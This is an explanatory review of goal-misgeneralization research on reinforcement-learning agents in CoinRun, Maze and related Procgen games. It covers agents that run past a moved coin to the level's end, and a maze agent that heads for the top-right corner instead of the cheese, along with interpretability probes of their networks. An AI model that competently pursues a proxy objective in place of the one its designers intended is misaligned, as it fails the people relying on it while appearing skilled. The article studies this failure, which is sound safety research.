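# What proxy goals in procedurally generated game agents are about

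## What are these games, and what is a proxy goal?

CoinRun is a simple platform game in which a character starts at the far left of a level, crosses pits, dodges saws and moving enemies, and collects a single coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward, and agents that learn the game by trial and error become very good at it. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) tested such an agent with the coin placed elsewhere in the level. The agent still jumped the pits and dodged the enemies, but it generally ran past the coin to the right-hand end.

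In a case like this, the agent pursues a proxy goal, which is something that was correlated with reward in training but isn't what the reward is given for, and that the agent keeps pursuing when the correlation no longer holds. In games like CoinRun, experimenters have reported proxy goals including a direction, a place in a maze, a wall, a colour and a stock of keys.

### How the agents learn

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each step. Its policy is the function that turns what it observes into its next action. Training adjusts the policy so that the total reward it can expect goes up, with later rewards counting for less than earlier ones. If r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later and so on, the quantity to maximize is the expected value of

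r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99: a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17, so there is a mild pressure to hurry. The game agents discussed here mostly use γ = 0.999, which is far more patient. A good player needs between 50 and 500 steps for a CoinRun level. At that discount a coin worth 10 points counts for about 9.5 at the start of the shortest levels and about 6 at the start of the longest.

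These agents are neural networks with two outputs. The actor assigns a probability to each possible action, and the critic estimates the discounted reward still to come. During training, when an action turns out better than the critic's estimate, the learning algorithm makes that action more likely in similar situations, and when it turns out worse, less likely. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm used in most of these studies, limits how far each update can shift the policy. After training, the actor alone determines what the agent does. Researchers can still use the critic to see which situations get high estimates, but these estimates may not match the actor's behaviour.

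Reward affects the agent only through these adjustments. The network's input is a picture of the game with no score in it, and experimenters test the agent without training it further. So when an agent runs past a coin at test time, it receives no signal that could correct its behavior.

### What the games vary and what they leave alone

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues at OpenAI built CoinRun because the usual reinforcement learning benchmarks trained and tested agents on the same levels, which makes it hard to tell skill from memory (*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). In CoinRun, a program builds each level from a number, so the supply of new levels is practically endless. With 100 training levels, the better of their two main network designs solved 99% of the levels it had trained on and 67% of unfamiliar ones. With 16,000 training levels, it solved about 98% of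 both.

The same group then extended the idea to a suite of 16 arcade-like games called Procgen, which Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) described in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. CoinRun was the first of these games. In each game, a program generates the level layout, selects the backgrounds and object artwork, and sets where and when objects appear. OpenAI's release note, *Procgen Benchmark* (2019), reported that agents need to train on 500 to 1,000 levels before they start to generalize. In some games, it took as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between performance on training levels and on unseen ones.

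Three of the games matter for what follows:

- **CoinRun.** The program varies the number and type of platform sections, the crates and the obstacles. It does not vary the ends of the level: the character always starts on the left and the coin is always on the right.
- **Maze.** A mouse looks for a piece of cheese in a maze of anything from 3×3 to 25×25 cells. In the original game the cheese can be anywhere, so an experimenter who wants its location to become a possible proxy has to fix it in place.
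- **Heist.** The player moves through a maze, picks up coloured keys, opens locks of the same colours and takes a gem. The keys it holds appear in the top right corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues turned this game into keys-and-chests, in which the reward comes from opening chests.

Each Procgen level can therefore be new in dozens of respects and still have the reward in the same place as every other level.

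The agent that Langosco and colleagues trained on these games has become more or less standard. It is a convolutional network, which scans an image for local patterns, and its actor and critic share most of their layers. It trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, which took roughly 30 hours on one graphics processor. Procgen agents stop depending on memorized levels once they train on 10,000 levels, so memorization is unlikely to explain anything this agent does.

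The agent has no memory, so each action depends only on the current 64×64-pixel image. Cobbe and colleagues designed the Procgen games to need little memory, and they found that networks with and without it scored about the same. Still, Procgen's version of CoinRun lacks the original's display of the character's speed in a corner of the image, so the agent cannot tell directly from a single frame whether it is rising or falling. It also cannot store a destination from one step to the next, so it has to find its target again in every image, unless the behaviour needs no target, as with a simple tendency to press right.

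The agent also receives less detailed images than a person watching sees. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023), which started from the same code and settings, notes that the program shrinks a 512×512 picture to 64×64 before the agent receives it. An object that a viewer recognizes at a glance may be only a few pixels in the agent's image.

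### When skill survives and the goal does not

Langosco and colleagues use "intended objective" for the reward the designers trained the agent on, and "behavioural objective" for what the agent appears, from its behaviour, to be optimizing. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent earns little reward in kinds of situations that were absent from training ("out of distribution") because it capably pursues an objective other than the intended one.

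Pursuing a proxy goal is different from simply losing skill. In their conference slides, Langosco and colleagues illustrate loss of skill with a CoinRun agent whose images they corrupted by changing the contrast. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both failures in a single agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot around a three-dimensional world. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near one edge of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that took the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that bot just as skilfully and collected repeated penalties, scoring worse than if it had stood still.

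These terms can be used without assuming anything about what goes on inside the network. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) introduced the term "behavioural objective" and defines it as the objective that a perfect method for inferring rewards from behaviour would recover. The paper notes that, by this definition, even bricks and bottle caps arguably have one. Shah and colleagues also don't require the agent to represent a goal internally, but they do require it to be capable of the intended task in the new setting, in the sense that a little extra training would bring out that ability. Otherwise they would count the failure as one of skill. Langosco and colleagues instead add a formal test for whether behaviour is goal-directed at all.

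According to Langosco and colleagues, goal misgeneralization has two necessary conditions. Training must be diverse enough for the agent to learn robust skills, and there must be a proxy that tracks reward in training but not afterwards. Without diverse training, agents tend to memorize sequences of actions. Cobbe and colleagues had seen this when they trained agents on one fixed sequence of levels. The agents became competent at the first several levels, but a test with levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. Such agents lack the skills to pursue a wrong goal competently. A proxy is necessary because an agent that succeeds in training must have been pursuing something that went along with reward there.

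CoinRun meets both conditions. Its levels vary enough to build the agent's skills, but the coin is always at the end during training, so training doesn't distinguish going to the coin from going to the end of the level. Adding another 100,000 levels of the same sort would not help. The two conditions do not guarantee a wrong goal, however, because an agent trained under them could still learn to go to the coin.

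*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) makes the idea of a proxy precise by sorting levels into two kinds. V(π, θ) is the expected discounted reward of policy π in level θ under the intended objective, and V′(π, θ) is the same quantity under the proxy. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that maximizes V′ there also maximizes V, and distinguishing otherwise. For example, a mouse's intended objective might be "go to the cheese" and the proxy "go to the corner". The level is non-distinguishing if the cheese is in the corner or on the only route to it, since the mouse will run into the cheese either way. It is distinguishing if the cheese is down a side passage.

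Training in non-distinguishing levels never penalizes an agent for pursuing the proxy as well as possible. A few distinguishing levels may not be enough to change that. Abdel Sadek and colleagues scale total reward from 0 to 1 and suppose that training gets within some margin ε of the best possible average. They prove that if distinguishing levels make up a share of training no larger than ε, some policy that pursues the proxy everywhere is within that margin. They do not prove that training will produce such a policy. In ordinary CoinRun, no levels are distinguishing when the proxy is "reach the right-hand end", so even perfect training would not determine whether the agent pursues the proxy or the intended goal.

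### How experimenters read off a proxy

Several goals can fit the same training levels, so experimenters build new levels to find out which one an agent has learned. They separate two features that always went together in training and watch which one the agent follows. *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, an early proposal for this kind of research, recommended testing models in environments that distinguish between the possible objectives and looking for proxies the models pursue competently.

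*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) uses the same design with image classifiers. In the training images, colour, shape and scale predict the right label equally well, so a network can rely on any of them. The test images combine the colour of one class with the shape of another, so the network's answer shows which cue it was using.

This test has two common versions for game agents. One moves the rewarded object away from its usual place, as with the coin. The other offers two objects, each sharing one feature with the object from training, and counts how often the agent reaches each one first. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, used the second version on a large scale in their own small mazes. They made 24 objects from four colours and six shapes, formed all 276 pairs, and ran every agent through 100 mazes per pair.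 They also recorded how often the agent reached neither object before time ran out, so that an agent that goes nowhere isn't mistaken for one that has no preference.

The counts need a baseline, because an agent can touch an object by accident. Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent would hit a coin it couldn't see. Ramanauskas and Şimşek paired a yellow line with an invisible object in their simplified maze. The agent stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time on its way to the line, so they treat 80% as a full preference. They also trained agents repeatedly, changing only the random seed (the number that fixes chance elements such as the network's starting weights). Some of the preferences changed, so a result from one trained agent may not hold for another.

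A test can only distinguish between goals that predict different behaviour. Moving the coin distinguishes "go to the coin" from "go to the end of the level", but not "keep moving right" from "go to the wall at the end", since both of those predict the same run. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that other objectives could explain their results, and they needed another experiment to tell the last two apart. Similarly, if an agent trained on a yellow line prefers a yellow gem to a red line, it is following colour rather than shape, but "yellow" is the experimenter's description. In the image, yellow is a combination of high red and green values and a low blue value, and the agent may be responding to only one of them.

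## What is the CoinRun agent heading for?

In its training levels, the CoinRun agent's behaviour fits at least four descriptions. It could be going to the coin, to the tall wall just behind the coin, to the right-hand end of the level regardless of what is there, or rightward with no destination. These descriptions never conflict in training, and because touching the coin ends the level, training never shows what the agent would do next.

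Researchers have since moved the coin, hidden it, let the character walk through the wall, and examined what the network responds to. The results are strong evidence that the agent isn't heading for the coin, and fairly strong evidence that it isn't heading for the wall. They help much less in telling whether it is heading for the right-hand end or just moving right.

### The coin

When Langosco and colleagues put the coin at a random reachable spot, agents from all ten random seeds mostly carried on to the right-hand end of the level. An agent that misses the coin and stays at the end gets no reward, and the level continues until the 1,000-step limit that Cobbe and colleagues set. Videos from a replication by Shah and colleagues show the agent doing this, dodging monsters and obstacles, leaving the coin behind and scoring zero when time runs out.

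In their paper *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) measured how often a character crossing the level picks up the coin by accident. They trained an agent in the same way as Langosco and colleagues and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins, where it got the coin 59.13% of the time. They also ran a script that randomly alternates between moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down, with no input from the screen. It got the coin 55.50% of the time, so the agent's success rate doesn't show that it usually goes for coins.

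With that many levels, chance would shift such a percentage by only a few tenths of a point, so the gap of 3.63 points is probably real. But it could arise without any interest in coins, because the trained agent avoids monsters, lava and dead ends better than the script and so should get further and pass more coins. Armstrong and colleagues favour this explanation. They also found the agent jumping endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

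The invisible-coin baseline that Langosco and colleagues used doesn't have this problem. Their trained agent missed the coin slightly less often than this baseline, so the coin may have attracted it weakly. (Armstrong and colleagues note that their scores look quite different from the earlier ones, and that one of the earlier researchers confirmed that the baselines differed.) When Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible to their trained agent, its average reward hardly changed. At most, a visible coin makes a small difference to where these agents go.

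An agent's failure to take the coin is better evidence about its goal when the coin is still ahead of it. In training the coin is always ahead of the character, so an agent at the end wall with a coin behind it is in a situation it has never met. If it doesn't turn back, it may simply not recognize a coin on that side. Armstrong and colleagues show a level in which the coin is still ahead and monsters stand near it. The ordinary agent stayed back on the left, although taking the coin would have ended the level and made the monsters irrelevant. A second agent, which the team had retrained to pursue coins, jumped straight to the coin.

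The ordinary agent's 59% can also be compared with the retrained agent's score. The team ran a proprietary algorithm called ACE on images from 50 levels with moved coins, without any reward information. It produced two guesses about what the training reward had been for, one corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin. After a person chose the coin, the agent trained for another 100,000 steps on that guess and then got the coin in 71.70% of test levels. A version that pursued the average of the two guesses, without a person's choice, got it in 65.42%. The agent retrained to seek the coin therefore scored only about 16 points higher than a script that ignores coins, and the ordinary agent covers less than a quarter of that gap. The retrained agent wasn't perfect, so the ordinary agent would cover an even smaller share of the gap between the script and a better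 coin-seeker.

### What changes when training includes moved coins

Difficulty detecting the coin, which is only a few pixels wide, is unlikely to explain why the agent ignores it. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents on sets of levels in which the coin was sometimes in a random place. When just 2% of the levels were like this (about 2,000 in a training set of 100,000), the agents ran past the coin far less often. The same kind of network can evidently learn to detect a coin in an unusual place and steer to it when its training includes some such levels.

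*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the same study, compared agents trained with 0, 2, 3, 6 and 11% of coins randomly placed. Failures of this kind became rarer as the share rose. One reader of the paper's graph estimated that they fell by roughly a factor of three at 2%. The researchers counted agents that died or got stuck separately, since we can't infer an agent's goal if it falls into a pit before it reaches the coin. The same reader noticed that deaths and stuck agents became somewhat more common with more random coins, and suggested that some agents had learned that running right was not enough before they were skilled enough to do anything more complicated.

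Shah and colleagues varied how far the coin moved instead of how often. They set its horizontal position in steps of a tenth of the level's length and let it drop until it landed on something solid. In one condition the coin could be anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level. That gave three possible positions, at 80, 90 and 100% of the way along, so the coin was a little short of the end in about two thirds of the training levels. Agents trained this way collected coins anywhere in the level, even far to the left of the training positions, which an agent that had only learned to search the last fifth of the level would not have done.

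Langosco and colleagues made a few training levels very different from the rest, while Shah and colleagues made most training levels slightly different. Either change was enough to correct the proxy in CoinRun, though rare counterexamples do not correct every proxy so easily.

The replication also shows that the original failure doesn't depend on one training setup. Shah and colleagues used V-MPO, another actor-critic algorithm, and gave their network a memory. They trained with ten random seeds, tested the best-scoring version of the network from each run on 1,000 levels, and averaged the results. Agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level still ran past it when it was in the middle. These agents could in principle have remembered a coin that had scrolled out of view, so a lack of memory can't be the whole reason agents leave coins behind.

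### The end wall

Moving the coin can't rule out that the agent is heading for the wall, because the wall stays where it was. To look for signs that the wall mattered, Langosco and colleagues gave the critic 950 images from the beginning, middle and end of CoinRun levels and from beyond the end. Some images had a coin in view and others didn't. The critic's average estimate was much higher at the end than at the beginning or in the middle. The coin's presence made no significant difference to the estimate at any stage.

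In ordinary levels, an accurate critic would give higher estimates near the end, because an agent there has a shorter wait for its reward and fewer chances to die on the way. Surprisingly, the estimate also stayed high at the end of levels where there was no coin to collect. A coin in the middle of a level, which is worth 10 points to an agent that takes it, didn't raise the estimate noticeably. The critic seems to have learned to respond to what the place before the reward looks like.

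This comparison uses averages, so it could miss a small effect. In an earlier test, the team tracked the critic's estimate through a single run in which the coin had been moved. The estimate may have risen a little when the coin appeared, but it rose far more when the agent was about to reach the far wall.

Langosco and colleagues used attribution maps to mark the pixels in the scene at the end that most affect the critic's estimate. For each pixel, they calculated how fast the estimate would change if that pixel changed slightly, then smoothed the result. The end wall stood out strongly, while the coin, the enemies and the saws stood out occasionally.

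A map should show whether a pixel raises or lowers the critic's estimate, but these signs were often hard to understand, and saws sometimes appeared to raise it. The researchers therefore used only the size of each effect. They concluded that the wall appeared to matter more than the coin, though the coin might still matter somewhat. The maps measure how tiny changes to pixels affect the critic's estimate, so they don't show what the critic would do if the wall were missing or what the actor responds to.

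### Walking through the wall

To find out whether the agent was heading for the wall, Langosco and colleagues changed the game so that the character could pass through the wall into the space beyond. An agent heading for the wall should stop there or come back after overshooting, while one that simply moves right should keep going.

The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. In a typical run, the critic's estimate was highest around step 35, when the character stood just left of the wall, where the coin would have been in training. The agent then moved on to places where the estimate was lower.

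Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor and the critic learned different proxies. They describe the actor's proxy as a direction ("move right") and the critic's as a location (the spot at the wall). The two can differ because the critic doesn't choose actions.

The researchers attribute the difference to the actor and the critic having different inductive biases, meaning built-in tendencies to learn some patterns more easily than others. The training levels may provide a simpler reason. In those levels the end wall was solid and the coin ended the level, so the actor could press right up to the last step and never needed to stop. The critic had to estimate future reward from each image, and images showing the end wall came shortly before a reward. Neither task required telling the coin from its surroundings, so each part may have learned only what its own task required.

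On this account, the 114 crossings show only that the agent doesn't stop at the wall. The agent could still be using the wall as a cue. It might move toward the wall when the wall is in view, then keep going because it never learned to do anything else on arrival. Its failure to come back is also weak evidence, because once it has passed through, the wall is on its left, like a missed coin, and an end wall never appeared there in training.

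The agent may also be heading for the right-hand end of the level, depending on what "end" means. It ran past the coin's usual place, so "end" would have to mean the furthest point to the right that the character can reach. An agent heading there would go through the wall. In 2021, Koch and colleagues wrote that the agent had learned to reach the far right end, but they also classed its behaviour as a tendency to move right. The later paper settled on "move right", and the permeable wall is the main reason to prefer that wording.

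Because the character always starts on the left, moving right also means moving away from the start and into parts of the level it hasn't visited yet. A mirrored level, with the start on the right and the wall on the left, could separate these possible goals. So could a level in which the character starts in the middle and the coin is a short way to its left.

"Move right" oversimplifies the agent's behaviour. The agent times its jumps and avoids saws, and in the level with monsters that Armstrong and colleagues describe, it stayed on the left and didn't advance. It would be more accurate to say that the agent moves right when it can do so safely. This description leaves open whether such a tendency should be called a goal.

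### What the network detects

In 2020, before any of these experiments, another team trained a CoinRun agent and examined what its network had learned to detect. The agent trained for about 2 billion steps, ten times as many as Langosco and colleagues used, and failed only about one level in 200. The team collected a few thousand frames from its play and grouped the activity in one of the network's middle layers into a small number of features. Then they looked at the pieces of image to which each feature responded most strongly.

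Many of the features were easy to label. One responded to coins, and others responded to short left-facing walls, long left-facing walls, and the top or right edge of the screen. The team also traced how features contributed to the critic's estimate and found that coins generally raised it. This seems hard to reconcile with the idea that the coin makes no difference to the critic.

An error during one run supports the idea that this critic responded to coins. The coin is the only reward in the game, so the critic's estimate can be read as a discounted probability of finishing the level. For a single step, the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% because the network responded to a curved, yellow-brown background shape next to a wall as if it were a coin. The jump was too brief to affect what the agent did.

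But when Koch, Langosco and their co-workers later put this published model into levels with moved coins, it behaved like their own agents. It ignored the coin unless it ran into it by accident, and went right to the end of the level. A network can therefore contain a coin detector, and its critic can give higher estimates when the detector is active, even though its actor doesn't go to coins.

The 2020 team had already warned that the critic can divide credit between coins and long walls in many ways, because both appear at the end of every level. Suppose its estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both give the same total in ordinary levels, so training doesn't favour either. The network therefore contains the same ambiguity that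 experimenters face when they watch the agent play.

The coin feature was also less specific than its label suggests. The original version of CoinRun shows the character's speed as two small squares in the top left corner of the image, and the coin feature responded strongly when one of them was white, which meant that the character was moving right at full speed. The team suspected that the network identified objects from small arrangements of pixels. When they tried to generate images that would excite a given feature as strongly as possible, a method that works well for networks trained on photographs, they got featureless clouds of colour. Their explanation was that CoinRun doesn't require much visual ability. An agent can solve it with simple visual shortcuts, which work on the images it trains on and behave unpredictably elsewhere. If so, the "coin" that the network detects may be a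 few yellow pixels in familiar surroundings. (Whether that makes the agent's proxy goal a shortcut too is a further question.)

Still, the features affected the agent's behaviour. When the team edited the network to remove its saw feature, the share of levels the agent lost to saws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%. The original agent lost 32.20% when the saws were invisible, so the edited network must have had other ways to detect them. A second edit did the same for enemies moving left. Removing the coin feature from one copy of the agent, and the wall and screen-edge features from others, would test more directly which of these features the actor relies on.

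The features became easy to label only when the agent had trained on many levels. With 100 training levels, the critic's estimate rose smoothly through each level, as though the network had memorized how many steps remained, and its features concentrated on irrelevant background objects. Two researchers rated features from two agents at each training size and found, on average, about 20% interpretable with 100 levels and about 84% with 100,000. The team called these ratings illustrative because they were subjective and the raters could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on.

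"Understanding RL Vision" suggests that a network develops clear features for the aspects of a game that vary. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects, and the clearest features were in the layer that located objects. By the same reasoning, training would do little to make the network treat the coin and the end wall as unrelated, because they always appear together.

Koch, Langosco and their colleagues used the 2020 team's tools to examine how the published model responded to a moved coin. The coin generally no longer raised the critic's estimate. When they repeated the search for features with images from the new levels, coins appeared in several features, some of which also included saws or coloured ground. The researchers thought the model might recognize coins partly by their surroundings, but they called the results somewhat inconclusive.

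Jacob Hilton, who led the 2020 work, replied that the agent is undoubtedly best described as trying to get to the end of the level, not to the coin. He had doubts about the comparison of features, because the published model was trained on the original CoinRun, while the levels with moved coins came from the Procgen version, which has no speed squares. The test images therefore differed from the training images in more than the coin's position. This could matter a good deal for a coin feature that also responds to those squares.

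Hilton also pointed out that the team had used the new levels both to select the important features and to measure their effects, so the old coin feature might still have raised the estimate a little without being selected. If its contribution did fall, the feature could have responded less to a moved coin or the critic could have given it less weight, and he suspected a mixture of both. A feature also doesn't necessarily depend mainly on coins when they appear in most of its example images, because the method picks only the most extreme examples.

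These objections leave it unclear how the published model represents a coin in an unusual place. They matter less to the question of where CoinRun agents go, because the agents that Langosco and colleagues trained and tested within the Procgen version also ran past the coin.

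## What does the maze agent head for when the cheese is moved?

A CoinRun agent can get through most of a level by moving right whenever that is safe, so its runs don't show clearly whether it is heading for a place. Mazes are more informative because the route to a place often starts by leading away from it. In their first Maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues changed the game so that the cheese was always in the top-right corner. The mouse started at the bottom left of a new maze in every level. The agent had to get through unfamiliar corridors to earn its reward, but it never had to find out where the cheese was.

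When the researchers put the cheese at random spots, the agent ignored it and went to the top-right corner. The mazes contain no loops, so each has only one direct route to the corner. This behavior can be seen only in levels where the cheese lies off that route, called distinguishing levels.

### Letting the cheese move a little

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the cheese at a random open square within a region at the top right, and enlarged that region from size 1 to size 16. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied these agents in detail in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). They explain that the size is the length of the region's side, so a region of size 5 covers 25 squares, some of them walls.

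Agents trained with larger regions earned more reward when the cheese could be anywhere. But they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, which Langosco and colleagues found somewhat surprising. The corner was already a poor guide to the cheese's position at much smaller sizes. The maze generator always leaves every second square of every second row open, so in all but the smallest mazes a 5×5 region at the top right has at least nine open squares. The cheese is in the corner square in at most about one in nine such levels.

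The agents got the cheese in nearly every training level. A mouse that only ran to the corner square would often miss it, so they must have learned something about finding cheese. They may have learned to go to the top-right region first and look for the cheese from there, which works well in training. In a large maze, the routes to different squares in that region are usually the same until the mouse is nearly there, so for most of the way the cheese's exact position doesn't affect the next move.

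The agents trained with regions of size 1 and 2 never pursued cheese outside the top-right 5×5 squares, but those trained with larger regions sometimes did. Peli Grietzer, who did the statistical work for Mini and colleagues, describes it more fully in *Behavioural statistics for a maze-solving agent* (2023). In the comments on that post, a team member reports that even the agent trained with a 15×15 region sometimes goes to the top right. The mazes have odd sizes from 3×3 to 25×25, so a 15×15 region covers the whole maze in seven of the twelve possible sizes.

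CoinRun agents were much easier to correct. When Shah and colleagues let the coin lie anywhere in the last fifth of the level, their agents learned to collect coins everywhere. A 5×5 region is also a fifth of the width and height of the largest maze, but the agent trained on it still passes up some of the cheese elsewhere. The comparison is rough, since Shah and colleagues used a different algorithm and gave their agents a memory. (Abdel Sadek and colleagues vary how often the cheese leaves the corner, rather than how far it strays.)

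### Which "top right"?

"Top right" could mean a corner of the image, a corner of the maze, or a habit of moving up and right. The first two differ because the game draws every maze on a 25×25 grid, placing smaller mazes in the middle and filling the space around them with wall. A maze's top-right square is therefore in the corner of the image only if the maze is 25×25. In a 3×3 maze, that square is close to the centre of the image.

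When the cheese was always in the corner of the maze, it appeared at twelve different places in the image, along a diagonal from near the centre to the top right. So the agent can't have succeeded by learning to go to just one of them. The top right corner of the image, for example, is solid wall in every maze but the largest.

The agent could still be heading as far towards the top-right corner of the image as the walls allow. In an ordinary level, that leads to the same cell as heading for the top-right corner of the maze, because the maze is square and its top-right cell is always open. Moving the cheese therefore doesn't distinguish these goals, however many levels an experimenter runs.

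Moving a small maze to another part of the grid would show whether the agent depends on the places in the image where cheese used to appear. But the maze's top-right square would still be the open square nearest to the image's top-right corner, so a full test would also need mazes with irregular outlines. Neither Langosco and colleagues nor Mini and colleagues report either kind of test.

One statistical result looks relevant. The team tried to predict whether the agent would reach the cheese from a single measurement at a time. The distance from the cheese to the maze's top-right square was a useful predictor. A measure based only on the cheese's position in the 25×25 grid did slightly worse than always guessing that the agent would reach the cheese. Peli Grietzer points out that grid coordinates mean the same thing in every level, whereas the maze's top-right square changes from level to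 level and takes more computation to identify.

That result seems to favour the corner of the maze, but the grid measure, which was the distance from the cheese to the grid's bottom-left corner, was a poor proxy for closeness to the image's top-right corner. Cheese in the bottom-right corner of a 25×25 maze scores higher on it than cheese in the top-right corner of a 3×3 maze, although it is further from the image's top-right corner. A fairer comparison would use the distance from the cheese to that corner of the image. Even then, we would learn only which cheese attracts the agent, not where the agent goes when it passes the cheese by.

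### Up and right

A simple habit of pressing up and right is easier to rule out. The corridors force detours left and down, so an agent with only that habit would get stuck in dead ends, but these agents almost always solved their training mazes.

Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested one of the same pretrained networks more directly. In a maze without cheese, the agent moved up with a probability of more than 80%, which could mean that it favored moving up or that it was heading for the corner. They then built a maze in which the agent could go up or take a step left that brought it closer to the corner. It went left with 96% probability. The test covered only one position in one maze, but the result agrees with what the training record implies.

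*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* could be read as evidence for the habit. It examines the agent trained with a 5×5 region and finds channels near the end of the network (a channel is a grid of values computed from the image) that correspond to single moves, such as "go up" and "go right". In a test on 1,000 15×15 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, silencing the "go up" channel raised the share in which the mouse found the cheese from 40% to 52%. The channel had evidently been sending the mouse up when it should have gone elsewhere.

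Any agent that moves one square at a time needs some signal for the next step, so these channels do not amount to a general leaning. In the study's 25×25 mazes, at forks where the "go right" channel was highly active, the mouse went right and the cheese lay that way in 98% of cases when the cheese was in its training region. When the cheese was outside that region, the mouse still went right in 98% of cases, but right led to the cheese in only 33% and to the corner in the other 65%. The channel seems to carry the next step of a route that often leads to the corner.

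Alternatively, the agent could prefer the branch that leads further up and right at each fork, without heading for any particular square. Some of its runs fit this better than a trip to the corner. Mini and colleagues show the same agent, trained with a 5×5 region, stopping short of the top-right corner or settling towards the bottom right. But in training, this agent only had to reach the corner square when the cheese was there. Trim and Grayston also put the mouse in the top-right corner with the cheese at the bottom left. It moved down with a probability of about 51%, rather than staying or setting off for the cheese.

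Another experiment by Mini and colleagues suggests that the agent's behaviour depends on the maze's layout as well as on directions on the screen. They altered a maze so that its open squares reached further up on the right, and recorded how this changed the activity halfway through the network. When they added that change to the network's activity in other positions, the mouse became more likely to go to the top-right corner. Subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to go there, so the change does not simply control how strongly the agent is drawn to the corner. The experiment still suggests that the network responds to how far up and right the corridors extend. The most precise description these experiments support is probably that the agent follows the corridors towards the upper right of the maze.

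### Five thousand forced choices

Mini and colleagues ran the agent trained with a 5×5 region through 10,000 random mazes. They discarded mazes where the cheese was in the training region or the mouse didn't have to choose between the cheese and the corner. Each of the remaining 5,239 mazes had a "decision square" where the route to the cheese split from the route to the corner.

The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, usually going to it even when that meant leaving the route to the corner. People often describe this agent as ignoring cheese, but only the agent trained with the cheese fixed in the corner does so consistently.

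To find out what tips the choice, the team used logistic regression, a method that estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from several measurements. They settled on three distances:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the maze's top-right square;
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese;
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, ignoring walls.

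The agent was less likely to reach the cheese as each distance increased. Predictions based on all three distances were correct for 82.4% of the mazes held back for testing, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". Some errors are unavoidable because the agent draws each move at random from the probabilities its actor assigns.

The maze's layout helps to predict where the agent goes, which it wouldn't if the agent chose at random. Mini and colleagues conclude from this that the network has at least two goals, the cheese and the corner, and that the maze influences which one it pursues.

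The distance from the cheese to the corner was the most useful of the three predictors. Removing it lowered accuracy to 75.9%, and using it alone gave 77.3%. Cheese seems to attract the mouse more strongly the closer it is to the corner where cheese used to be. The distance from the decision square to the corner was no use on its own.

Maze size, which was not measured, could account for part of this. Cheese can only be very far from the corner in a large maze, and a large maze also gives the mouse more chances to take a wrong turn. The success rate for cheese in the bottom-right corner was about 40% in 15×15 mazes but extremely low in 25×25 ones. However, the team also edited individual mazes by hand, changing where the cheese lay relative to the corner with as few side effects as they could manage. The mouse's choices changed as the statistics would suggest, so size is unlikely to explain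 the whole effect.

### Is cheese more attractive when it looks close?

The straight-line distance to the cheese is the most interesting of the three measurements because it shouldn't matter. Cheese just behind a wall can still be many steps away, and only the number of steps would matter to an agent that maximized discounted reward. Even that effect would be small, since with the discount factor of 0.999 that Langosco and colleagues used, 20 extra steps reduce the value of the cheese by only about 2%.

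Mini and colleagues report that the mouse goes for the cheese more often when the cheese is close in the image, even after accounting for walking distance. Suppose that in two mazes the cheese is 20 steps from the decision square, but in one it is just behind a wall and in the other it is far across the image. The reported effect would make the mouse more likely to go for the cheese in the first maze. Visibility can't explain this difference, because the agent sees the whole maze at every step. Mini and colleagues describe the pursuit of cheese as "perceptually activated" by visual proximity. This would make sense in a convolutional network, which combines neighbouring parts of the image before distant ones.

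The evidence for this is weaker than the paper's main text suggests. Cheese that is close in a straight line is usually also a short walk away (the correlation between the two distances was 0.886). Dropping walking distance from the regression lowered accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.9%, and dropping straight-line distance instead lowered it to 81.7%. Without either, the regression would use only the distance from the cheese to the corner, which gives 77.3%. So the cheese's distance from the decision square clearly matters, but either measure can largely replace the other.

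When measurements are this closely related, a regression can also misrepresent what each one contributes. The team checked for this by repeating the analysis with many different splits of the data and combinations of measurements. Both distances to the cheese kept the same sign throughout, which is reassuring, but straight-line distance could still be compensating for an error in how the regression models walking distance. For example, if the tenth extra step lowers the agent's chance of reaching the cheese more than the thirtieth does, a formula that treats all steps alike will miss part of the effect, and a related measurement can then account for it.

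Peli Grietzer's biggest source of doubt was a second batch of 10,000 runs, in which dropping the straight-line distance to the cheese did not reduce accuracy, although the team's other findings held up. He calls the procedure non-rigorous and the evidence for the effect of straight-line distance weak.

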